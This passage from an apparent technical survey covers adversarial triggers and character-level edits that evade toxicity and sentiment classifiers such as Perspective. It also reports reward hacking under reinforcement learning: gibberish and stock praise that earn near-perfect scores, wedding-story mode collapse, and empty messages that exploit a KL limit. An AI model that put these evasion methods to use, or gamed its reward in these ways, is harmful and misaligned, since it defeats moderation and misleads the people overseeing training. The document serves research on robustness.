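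Real posts remain difficult even for GPT-6 Sol, which had a macro-F1 of 0.682 on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter and 0.776 on HateXplain. These scores may be lower because people disagree about real posts far more than about HateCheck's texts, not necessarily because the model misread the posts. Giving models a dataset's own definition of hate speech changed up to 28% of their answers, but Paschalides and colleagues found that this significantly reduced agreement with the human labels as often as it improved it.

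## Searching for the inputs that move the score most

The tests so far check for weaknesses that somebody already suspected. A program that searches for the words with the largest effect on the score can find others.

### Why a program can't simply follow the gradient

For images, the search is a routine calculation. An image is a list of numbers for the brightness of its pixels. The gradient is the rate at which the classifier's loss (its error relative to a chosen label) changes with each number. To make a classifier label an image "cat", a program sets that as the label and repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

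Words can't be changed in small steps like this. A classifier turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and the loss also has a gradient with respect to that vector, but almost no point between two embeddings corresponds to a token.

In an invented example, each embedding has only two numbers. A text begins with "the", whose embedding is e = (1, 1), and the target label is "negative". The gradient of the loss at e is g = (0.5, −0.2). An ordinary gradient step subtracts g from e, which gives (0.5, 1.2). No token has that embedding, and the nearest one is still "the", so rounding to the nearest token undoes the step.

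Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoided this by considering only whole replacements. For each candidate embedding e′, their method estimates how much the loss would change,

estimated change = (e′ − e) · g,

and picks the candidate with the lowest value:

| Candidate | e′ | e′ − e | Estimated change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| window | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | −1.0 |
| plot | (0, 3) | (−1, 2) | −0.9 |
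| charming | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | +0.7 |

"Window" has the best estimate, but the estimate is accurate only if the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from "the" to the candidate. The rate often changes over such distances, so "plot" might do better in practice. Search programs therefore use the estimate to make a shortlist, then run the classifier on each candidate on it.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and three positions to fill, there are 90,000 possible single replacements. Checking each one exactly would take a separate run of the classifier, but one forward and one backward run give estimates for all of them.

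Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly replaced single characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto's centenary moved a classifier's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", to which it assigned a probability of 95%. They had far less success with whole words because they allowed only close synonyms. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, one or two such swaps changed the labels of 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Replacing "good" with "terrific" changed one review's label from negative to positive.

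### One trigger for every text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the requirement that the text stay natural and looked for something more general. A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens that pushes the score one way on almost any text it is added to. The search looks for the trigger t that minimizes

average over texts x of L(ỹ, f(t; x)),

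where t; x is the text with the trigger in front, f is the classifier, ỹ is the target label and L is the loss.

For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues started with "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews. They averaged the gradient over the batch, used the HotFlip estimate to shortlist 20 tokens for a position, and kept the one that lowered the actual loss most. They did this for each position from left to right, then repeated the process with another batch until the trigger stopped changing. Beam search, which keeps several of the best partial triggers instead of one, helped a lot in attacks on question-answering models but made little difference for classifiers.

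The target was an LSTM trained on the Treebank. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to the start of negative reviews cut it from 86.6% to 23.6%. The search had not used these reviews, so the triggers weren't tailored to particular texts.

The researcher chooses the trigger's length. A longer trigger lowers accuracy more but is easier to notice. On positive reviews, one word lowered accuracy to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%.

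Wallace and colleagues barred a long list of sentiment words from the search because they expected it to otherwise return triggers such as "amazing", from which they would have learned nothing new. With the most obvious shortcut removed by hand, the best trigger the search found was "zoning tapping fiennes".

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, ran the same search on the Treebank with sentiment words allowed. Their newest references are from 2021, so the experiments are probably older than the paper. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews:

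| Words added | How they were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.0% |
| bad, much, characters | Most frequent words in negative reviews | 38.1% |
| bad bad bad | By hand | 37.8% |
| pointless sooooo lifeless | Best of many random draws | 11.3% |
| sucks lifeless lifeless | Gradient search | 8.6% |

The gradient hardly helps here, because strong sentiment words are so easy to find that random draws do nearly as well. People would also call the winning trigger negative. The classifier errs by letting its three words outweigh a whole review of praise, much as polite words diluted hateful posts in the tests by Gröndahl and colleagues.

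### Triggers that read like English

A moderator would notice "zoning tapping fiennes" at once, and a simple program could flag it because its words are rare. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that these words have an average frequency of 14 in the Treebank, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. They searched for triggers that would be harder to spot, using a network that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase close to English. Unlike words, those numbers can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the gradient.

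A newer method that searches for fluent triggers also barred sentiment words. Its trigger "The accident forced the empty windows shut down" lowered an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%. An unrestricted trigger of the same length, found with the method of Wallace and colleagues, lowered it to 15.5%, so requiring fluency made the trigger somewhat weaker. People judged 44% of the texts from the newer method natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for real text.

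The sentence about the accident contains no banned words, but it describes a misfortune. Banning a list of words still allows other words with gloomy associations. The more fluent a trigger is, the more likely its meaning is relevant to the label.

That problem appears in the work of Arockiaraj and colleagues, who allowed only certain sequences of parts of speech and penalized phrases that the language model GPT-2 found improbable. Triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" lowered accuracy on positive reviews to as little as 4%. These triggers read well, but they are insults, so a classifier has some reason to count them as negative. The most recent searches use a stronger model to make the text fluent. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), which optimizes text to steer language models, has a larger model rewrite the unreadable string as coherent text halfway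 through the search, then resumes the search from the rewritten text.

Arockiaraj and colleagues also tried to repair the classifier by generating triggers and training it on them, 100 times over. Its accuracy on negative reviews with triggers rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews didn't fall.

### Searches against toxicity classifiers

HotFlip needs the classifier's weights, which Jigsaw never released for Perspective. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a substitute toxicity classifier on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments and ran HotFlip on it, changing single characters until 13,815 toxic comments no longer scored as toxic. They then trained a second network to imitate the search by predicting which character to change and what to replace it with. On the substitute classifier, this network needed about 5 changes per comment, compared with 56 for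 random changes. It was also 19 to 39 times faster than a HotFlip search of similar quality.

They used it on 136 toxic sentences and sent the results to Perspective. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the sentences dropped below 0.7, the threshold for "toxic". Scores between 0.3 and 0.7 counted as uncertain, so the 42% includes sentences rated uncertain rather than non-toxic. Some scores fell much further, such as that of a complaint about sales figures being "total bullshit", which went from 0.79 to 0.07 when the word became "bullshkt". In a check of a closely related version of the attack, human annotators still called 87.6% of the altered sentences toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

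The search did not use Perspective, so whatever it exploited must exist in both classifiers. The simplest possible explanation is the dependence on familiar spelling described earlier, which Jigsaw later reduced. The experiment shows that an outsider can find such edits automatically, but it adds little about how either classifier scores insults whose spelling it recognizes.

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) describes ToxicTrap, an attack that needs only the classifier's scores. It uses occlusion to find the words that affect the score most, then replaces them one at a time with misspellings or words with similar embeddings until the classifier labels the text harmless. Automatic checks reject a replacement that is a different part of speech or changes the estimated meaning too much.

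ToxicTrap succeeded on nearly every toxic comment that two DistilBERT classifiers had recognized, after about 50 queries each. "The village idiot" went from a toxicity of 93% to less than 0.1% when "douche" replaced "idiot". Bespalov and colleagues then used successful attacks for adversarial training:

| Classifier | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments, toxic or not | 99.3% | 60.3% |
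| Jigsaw comments, several kinds of toxicity | 98.8% | 71.7% |
| Tweets: hateful, offensive or neither | 72.2% | 11.2% |

Performance on ordinary text hardly changed. Training the tweet classifier on five other attacks instead lowered ToxicTrap's success rate to 6.1%, so the defence isn't limited to attacks the classifier has seen. However, F1 on ordinary tweets fell from 0.73 to 0.69. The attack still succeeded more than half the time on Jigsaw's comments.

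These rates overstate the classifiers' errors, because some replacements remove the offence. One tweet complained about a band's "shitty arena tour", and the attack counted as a success when the classifier accepted "lousy arena tour", which most readers would also accept. Adversarial training then labels the "lousy" version as offensive and may teach the classifier to flag harmless text. This can happen more often when the rule for synonyms is looser. When ToxicTrap used only word replacements on the tweets, its success rate rose from 34% with the 5 nearest words to 70% with the 50 nearest.

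### What a trigger reveals about the classifier

The trigger a search finds depends on the rules of the search, such as the ban on sentiment words. When Wallace and colleagues restarted their search from different starting points, it also found different triggers that worked about equally well. So a trigger doesn't necessarily show what the classifier treats as most toxic or negative, even though nothing else the search tried scored higher.

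A trigger may also succeed because it changes what the text means. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis that includes attacks on a fact-checking model, 8 of the 18 best triggers were negation words such as "nothing" and "nobody". The strongest cut the model's F1 to 0.014, but it also reversed the meaning of the claims the model was checking.

Even if the meaning stays the same, a trigger can work for two different reasons. It may contain a lexical shortcut, a cue that was associated with the label in the training data, or it may instead exploit a quirk of one network.

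**Looking in the data.** One way to tell them apart is to check whether the trigger's words went with the target label in training. Wallace and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI),

PMI = ln[ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ],

which is zero when the word and the label are unrelated. For the invented identity term used earlier, found in comments that are 60% toxic when 10% of all comments are, it is ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.8.

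They applied it to SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which ordinary words predict the labels. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence made a model answer "contradicts" for 99.4% of the pairs in which that sentence followed from the first. No word in SNLI has a higher PMI with "contradicts" than "nobody". Of the 30 trigger words they list, 23 are in the top 5% by PMI for their target label. Words taken from the top of the PMI ranking without any search, such as "no" and "tv", also cut accuracy on the same pairs to between 1% and 4%. These triggers are clearly shortcuts from the data. *MINIMAL* (2021) likewise concludes that a researcher can find such triggers by mining either the model or its dataset.

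The sentiment triggers are harder to classify. "Comedy" may well be a cue learned from the data, since Arockiaraj and colleagues found that it was one of the three most frequent words in positive reviews after very common words were removed. "Zoning" and "tapping" are so rare that chance may have tied them to one label. A network can learn that chance association or barely learn the word at all.

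Two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights should learn the same strong cues but different quirks. Wallace and colleagues saw signs of both in question answering. A trigger for "why" questions, built for one model, made a second model give the planted answer 50% of the time. When they deleted some of the trigger's tokens, including punctuation, the rate rose to 73%, although every deletion weakened the trigger on the original model. The deleted tokens had relied on quirks of the first model, while "why", "how" and "because" worked on both.

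The fluent sentiment triggers that Song and colleagues built for an LSTM also transferred to BERT, lowering its accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Triggers built for a classifier of Treebank reviews lowered the accuracy of a classifier of IMDb reviews by 29 and 18 points, respectively. Part of what the search found must therefore be common to film reviews or to the way networks learn from them. But this doesn't show that it is part of what people mean by a positive review, because both collections share the habits of film reviewers.

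### Can a strange cue be a real one?

A cue that looks meaningless to people may still predict the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that this explains many attacks on image classifiers. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates with it after an adversary makes the worst change allowed. By this definition, an identity term in skewed training data is useful but not robust, because it predicts the label in that data but anyone can add it to a harmless comment.

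To test the idea, they took photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and altered each one imperceptibly until a network mistook it for a randomly chosen category. They relabelled the photographs with the mistaken categories, so a dog might be labelled "cat", and trained a new network on them. To a person, the labels looked random. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The imperceptible changes must have contained real information about the categories.

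This does not hold for every attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got 62.0% accuracy. They then used photographs altered to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. A network trained on these reached only 11.3%, about the level of guessing. These attacks exploit a flaw in one network's weights, and the altered photographs contain almost nothing another network could learn from.

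Crawford and colleagues also estimated how common each kind is by checking whether four more networks with different starting weights reacted to the same change. About 40% of the successful attacks had little effect on the other networks when the changes were very small, but only 0.2% did when the changes were almost three times as large. Replacing a word isn't a tiny change, so by analogy most triggers might rely on shared cues, though results from images are weak evidence about text.

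*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports contrary evidence from an attack on Jev, a commercial model that answers whatever classification question a developer writes. A suffix optimized on a question about computer science also flipped 90–100% of Jev's answers about sport, chemistry and other subjects. A string that works regardless of the question can't reflect the model's concept of any of these subjects, so it probably exploits a quirk of Jev.

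The two kinds of weakness need different repairs. A cue in the data will return whenever someone trains a classifier on that data, so the data or the training method has to change. A quirk of one network's weights tends to disappear when several separately trained networks score the text together, because a trigger must then work on all of them. The distinction matters for reward models too, since the same searches apply to them. But when a single classifier supplies the reward for training a language model, the training rewards whatever raises that classifier's score, whether it is a cue in the data or a quirk of the weights.

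## Reinforcement learning against a sentiment classifier

Reinforcement learning changes the language model that writes the text, whereas a trigger search changes a few words of the text itself until the classifier's score moves. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and its reward is the score of a toxicity or sentiment classifier, called the *reward classifier*.

### The loop

In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt, such as a passage from a novel, and writes a continuation by picking each token at random according to the probabilities the policy assigns. The reward classifier scores the continuation. The training program then adjusts the policy's weights so that continuations that scored better than expected become more likely and the others less likely. The next round starts from the updated policy.

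Suppose a policy writes four continuations of a scene in a police station, and their log odds of being positive are 3, 1, 0 and −4. The average is 0, so training makes the first continuation more likely and the last one less likely. If the constable smiles in the first one, smiling becomes slightly more likely. A single score doesn't show which word raised it, but over thousands of continuations, the words that raise the score appear more often in the rewarded texts.

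Reinforcement learning requires many scores from the classifier but no access to its weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used two million continuations to train each policy.

Reinforcement learning is very good at finding a one-word shortcut if there is one. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a test in which researchers added half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". By the end of training, nearly every response contained the word, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

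### A penalty for leaving ordinary language

If a policy is trained only to maximize a score, the best policy always writes the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is true even when the reward is perfect. If one story really were the best possible, the policy would write only that story, so a good classifier is not enough to produce varied output.

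The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the original language model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes it as common practice. For each text, the penalized reward is

R = r − β log(π/ρ),

where r is the classifier's score, π is the probability of the text under the policy, ρ is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(π/ρ) over the policy's own output is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the two models. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

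In an invented example, a string of gibberish has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under the original model and scores +8, while ordinary text scores 0. For a policy that writes only the gibberish, π is 1 and log(π/ρ) is 23. At β = 1, its penalized reward is 8 − 23 = −15, which is worse than the 0 the original model gets for ordinary text. At β = 0.3, it is 8 − 6.9 = 1.1, so the gibberish gets a higher reward than ordinary text.

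The best policy usually mixes texts instead of writing only one. For a given prompt, training tries to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ρ(y)),

where the sums run over all possible texts y and the probabilities π(y) add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one text to another can't improve the total. This is possible only if r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) has the same value for every text. Solving for π(y) gives

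π(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation and describes the result as the original policy tilted exponentially by the reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

In the example, the formula multiplies the probability of the gibberish by exp(8/β) and leaves the weight of ordinary text at about 1:

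| β | exp(8/β) | Gibberish relative to ordinary text | Share of output that is gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,981 | 0.0000003 | 0.00003% |
| 0.5 | 8.9 million | 0.0009 | 0.09% |
| 0.4 | 485 million | 0.05 | 4.6% |
| 0.35 | 8.4 billion | 0.84 | 46% |
| 0.3 | 381 billion | 38 | 97% |

As β falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the output goes from mostly ordinary text to almost pure gibberish. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in practice. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it. With β high enough to prevent this, the policy never started to learn.

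Ziegler and colleagues avoided the problem in some of their experiments by adjusting β during training. They raised β when the divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short. For positive stories, the target was 10 nats. A text whose log-probability is 10 nats higher under the policy than under the original model is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy, so the target still allows large changes.

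The best setting also depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested a small language model at β = 0.3 on two tasks, with eight attempts per problem. On a planning task, the model solved 82.5% of the problems, and its solutions stayed about as varied as the original model's. On a mathematical task, it solved only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that had the model rehearse correct solutions from earlier in training.

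### Gibberish with a near-perfect score

Ziegler and colleagues tested what happens without the penalty. They trained a small transformer classifier on Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative, and used its log odds that a text was positive as the reward. The policy was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they had adapted to books. It read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and added 24 more.

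Without a penalty, the policy responded to every listed prompt with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average reward was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

This output is *degenerate text*, meaning text that scores very high but is gibberish, repetitive or the same whatever the prompt. This example is all three. Korbak and colleagues would expect the repetition across prompts from any reward that gives one continuation the top score for every prompt. The continuation is gibberish because the classifier scores it wrongly, since no reader would call it the happiest way to continue a novel. The string works much like the universal triggers in the previous section, although a language model found it by trial and error. "Easily" and "instantly" sound like praise from product reviews, so the classifier may have learned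 them as cues, but that is a guess from the words alone.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varied output. The continuations did vary, but they were still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and they scored just as high. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) explains why variety wasn't enough:

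−KL(π, ρ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log ρ(y).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, so an entropy bonus supplies only the first of the KL penalty's two terms. The second is the average log probability of the policy's texts under the original model. *RIFF* (2024), which trained a model to paraphrase, calls this second term a grammar reward. The term is −23 for the invented gibberish. Without it, a policy can get the entropy bonus by writing many different kinds of gibberish.

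### Stock praise for any film

Removing the penalty doesn't always produce gibberish. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy et al., 2022) introduced RL4LMs, a software library for training language models by reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a small GPT-2 continued the opening of an IMDb film review for 48 tokens, and a DistilBERT classifier trained on IMDb reviews supplied the reward.

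The table compares the original model with policies trained with and without the penalty. Perplexity measures how badly GPT-2 predicts a text, so fluent text usually has a low value. The next column gives distinct word pairs as a share of all word pairs. The last two columns give average human ratings, where higher means more positive or more coherent.

| | Classifier's score | Perplexity | Different word pairs | Rated positivity | Rated coherence |
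|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| With the penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| Without the penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 | 4.36 | 3.16 |

The unpenalized policy learned to write stock praise, such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!", regardless of context. When the prompt was a thoughtful review of Ingmar Bergman's war film *Shame*, the policy recommended "these movies" three times and gave ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5. When the prompt was a plot summary about a jealous wife who disappears, it praised a wonderful family film called "A Very Merry Christmas".

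Human raters also found this text more positive than the penalized policy's, so the higher score partly reflected a real difference in sentiment, but they rated it less coherent. The raters agreed with each other only weakly, but both differences were statistically significant. A second training algorithm gave nearly the same result without the penalty, with a score of 0.858 and a perplexity of 41.4, so the stock praise wasn't limited to one algorithm.

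Three differences between the experiments may explain why this policy wrote readable praise while the one trained on Amazon reviews wrote gibberish. "I highly recommend this movie" is a natural sentence in a film review, so the original model already gave it a fair probability. Training was also much shorter. Finally, the reward was a score between 0 and 1, which can hardly rise once the classifier is practically certain, whereas a log-odds reward can keep rising as the text gets stranger. Neither study tested these explanations separately.

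The penalized policy wasn't free of stock praise either. It ended the review of *Shame* by recommending that people buy the DVD.

### The wedding parties

A policy can also collapse onto one subject while still writing good English. The best-known case is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the Ziegler paper, retold in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. While Christiano was at OpenAI, researchers there accidentally trained a GPT model too far against a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

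The story usually led plausibly to the wedding, but at least once the model ended it with a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding party. The researchers used only prompts from fiction, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI didn't investigate further. The post contains no sample stories and doesn't report the strength of any penalty, so the case illustrates a kind of failure but is weak evidence of how often it happens.

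The likely explanation is that the sentiment predictor was weak. A reader might find a story that ends with a recovery, a reunion or a new job as happy as one that ends with a wedding. A weak predictor is probably much more confident that the wedding is positive, because the words used to describe weddings are almost always positive. If so, a wedding is the highest-scoring way to continue nearly any story.

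An extension of the invented example shows how the same reward can lead to either kind of collapse. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the original model's stories ends with a wedding, and that these stories score +5. Gibberish still has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and scores +8, and everything else scores 0. The optimal policy then writes:

| β | Ordinary stories | Weddings | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
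| 1 | 98.5% | 1.5% | practically none |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 0.06% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.2 | practically none | 23% | 77% |

Gibberish scores higher than text about weddings, but wedding text is a million times as likely before training, so it becomes dominant first as the penalty weakens. A penalty strong enough to prevent gibberish may therefore be far too weak to prevent wedding text.

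The post on mode collapse suggests that the section break may be an early example of power-seeking, because a new section frees the model from the constraints of the old story. A simpler explanation is that section breaks are common in fiction, so the KL penalty for writing one is small. A wedding is also a fairly ordinary way to open a new section, whereas a wedding in the middle of a police interview would be very improbable under the original model.

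Collapse into gibberish is easier to notice than collapse into wedding stories. A person can recognize gibberish from one sample, and a program can detect it by its high perplexity. Each wedding story may look fine by itself, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the answers to many different prompts.

### What the penalty fixes and what it leaves

The KL penalty preserves fluency by penalizing text that the original model would rarely write. How well this works depends on how good the original model is. In another task, Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a policy to write a sentence using a given set of words, which the original model did badly. Even with the penalty, the policy repeated parts of its input. Starting from a model already trained on example sentences largely solved the problem.

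An accident at OpenAI shows that a policy can remain fluent when it is trained toward the wrong goal. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a programming error reversed the sign of the reward in a run meant to produce positive text. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also changed the penalty so that training still favoured natural language. Raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

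The penalty also leaves the classifier's ranking unchanged. If two texts are equally likely under the original model, the optimal policy writes them in the ratio

π(a)/π(b) = exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

A larger β brings this ratio closer to 1, but the text with the higher score always becomes more likely relative to the other. The DistilBERT classifier from the Hugging Face course gave "This film was filmed in France" log odds about 4.5 higher than the same sentence with Afghanistan. If those log odds were the reward, then at β = 1 the optimal policy would multiply the original model's odds of writing the France sentence rather than the Afghanistan one by about 90. Both sentences are fluent, so perplexity wouldn't reveal the change.

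Some bad strategies diverge so little from the original model that even a strict limit on divergence doesn't exclude them. Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to write a teacher's side of a conversation. Mixtral, an openly downloadable language model, wrote the student's side and also served as the original model. The reward was a DistilBERT classifier's score, between 0 and 1, for each of the student's replies. Because a constant penalty had proved hard to tune, the researchers built a policy that could not exceed a fixed total divergence for the whole conversation.

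With a limit of 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. Because empty replies are short, many more of them fit into the 256 tokens of a conversation, and their scores added up. The policy used most of the 20 nats on its first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself would continue the pattern in the transcript, so further empty messages used almost none of the limit. With 10 nats, the policy also moved towards empty messages, but less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and rated the original model's teacher better than the 20-nat policy's in 89% of cases.

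Adding up the scores is as much at fault here as the classifier, and no particular word earned the reward, but the experiment is still relevant to the penalty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would have a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, a policy can stay within 10 nats of the language model while moving further than that from what people write, because the penalty measures only the distance from the model.

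Since the penalty can't correct the classifier's ranking, Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the classifier. They showed people four continuations at a time and asked them to choose the most positive and happy one. They used 5,000 of these choices to train a reward model, which scores text by predicting human preferences. For 77% of 1,024 book passages, people preferred the continuations from the policy trained with this reward model to those from the policy trained with the Amazon classifier.

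Judging from the samples, the reason may be that the policy trained on the Amazon classifier sometimes slipped into the language of reviews, although it wrote fluent English with the penalty. One adventure story, in which a woman rises calmly to face a man called Gunnar, continued "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." Another story ended with the advice to "read it again". Other samples from this policy were ordinary storytelling. The policy trained on human choices wrote about people smiling, thanking each other and looking contented.

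The 77% probably overstates the advantage somewhat, because the judges came from the same labelling company as the people whose choices had trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such a comparison shows how well a policy fits the labellers' judgements, not whether those judgements capture what matters. The judgements were also noisy, with two labellers picking the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

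Human choices can also introduce shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues used the same method to train policies to summarize texts, with 60,000 choices each for news articles and Reddit posts. The policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and these made up 98% of the news summaries and 71% of the Reddit summaries. The labellers preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases for news and 96% for Reddit, but the researchers thought the human-written ones were better. They suspect that many labellers saved time by checking for copying, which is an easy way to tell that a summary is accurate.

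## Reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier

A toxicity classifier can supply the reward in two opposite ways. To make a language model politer, developers reward continuations that score low. To learn what makes a chatbot offensive, testers train a second model to write questions and reward it when the chatbot's replies score high.

The two goals require different amounts of change because most text isn't toxic. Suppose a language model writes toxic continuations 10% of the time. A policy that drops these and otherwise writes as before has a KL divergence of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1 nats, from the original model. In the invented wedding example, a policy that wrote only wedding stories would need a divergence of −ln 0.0001, or 9.2 nats. A policy can therefore reach low toxicity without settling on one subject. Questions that reliably draw an offensive reply are rare, so a policy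 trained to produce them has to diverge much further from the original model and is more likely to collapse.

### Bland text and missing groups

A reward for low toxicity doesn't favour good writing, because a thoughtful paragraph, a platitude and an empty reply can all have toxicity scores near zero. *Text Detoxification* (2025), which trains a model to rewrite toxic sentences, also rewards similarity in meaning to the original sentence, so a blank rewrite gets little reward. This doesn't work for a model that continues a prompt, because there is no original sentence to compare with.

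Avoiding identity terms can also raise the reward. The invented classifier described earlier gave "My neighbour is gay" a score of 0.6 and a similar sentence without an identity term a score of 0.1. If the reward is 1 minus the score, their rewards are 0.4 and 0.9. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy would cut the odds of writing the first sentence rather than the second by a factor of exp(0.5/0.2), or about 12.

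Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, expected biased classifiers to steer text away from minority groups in this way, and trained a less biased reward classifier to prevent it. They trained BERT on Civil Comments to do six tasks at once: detect toxicity, name its type, and recognize which genders, religions, races and sexual orientations a comment mentions. The tasks share every layer except the last. Presumably, learning to recognize groups as a separate task makes the network less likely to treat their names as signs of abuse.

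The extra tasks raised the classifier's F1 on toxicity from 0.766 to 0.894. Faal and colleagues didn't report false alarms on comments that mention groups, so the higher score is only indirect evidence of less bias. They also left out about 396,000 comments that fewer than half of the raters, but at least one, had called toxic, which makes the task easier.

They then used the classifier to train a small GPT-2, with a KL penalty and a target divergence of 18 nats. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. For each test prompt, the policy wrote 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scored them. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 70% to 4% for toxic prompts and from 23% to 0.5% for harmless ones.

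The table gives the same measure for prompts about particular groups, with the perplexity of the continuations:

| Prompts about | Toxic, GPT-2 | Toxic, policy | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 3.4% | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 2.0% | 81.1 | 74.2 |
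| Religion | 45.3% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity fell for every group, and fluency fell sharply only on religion. But these figures don't measure whether the policy still writes about the groups, so a policy that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned Black people would score just as well. Faal and colleagues also didn't train a policy on a classifier without the extra tasks, so their experiment doesn't show that the less biased reward made any difference.

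Their few printed samples are bland. Given an opening about two Asian girls talking, the policy wrote about a film studio and its key players, and given one about an unnamed woman, it wrote about her potential for growing a company. Without the KL penalty, the text became repetitive. One continuation got stuck on "the relationship with the relationship with the relationship", and three others ended by repeating a fragment of a word. Such repetition is harmless, so we shouldn't expect the classifier to score it as toxic.

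### Scoring the whole text or each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used Perspective itself as the reward classifier. In one version, the policy received a single reward at the end of each text, 1 minus the text's Perspective score. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to

Pⱼ₋₁ − Pⱼ,

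where Pⱼ is Perspective's score for the first j sentences together. A sentence that raises the score earns a negative reward.

Suppose the score of a three-sentence text is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.45 after the third. If an empty text scores 0, the rewards for the three sentences are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.15. These rewards show that the second sentence is the problem, which a single reward of 0.55 for the whole text would not show.

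The three rewards add up to −0.45, exactly 1 less than the reward for the whole text. The difference is 1 for any text because the intermediate scores cancel out. Both versions therefore rank texts in the same order, and any advantage of the second version comes from more efficient training rather than a better standard of toxicity. Both versions also reward dilution. The third sentence receives a positive reward although it doesn't remove the abuse in the second sentence.

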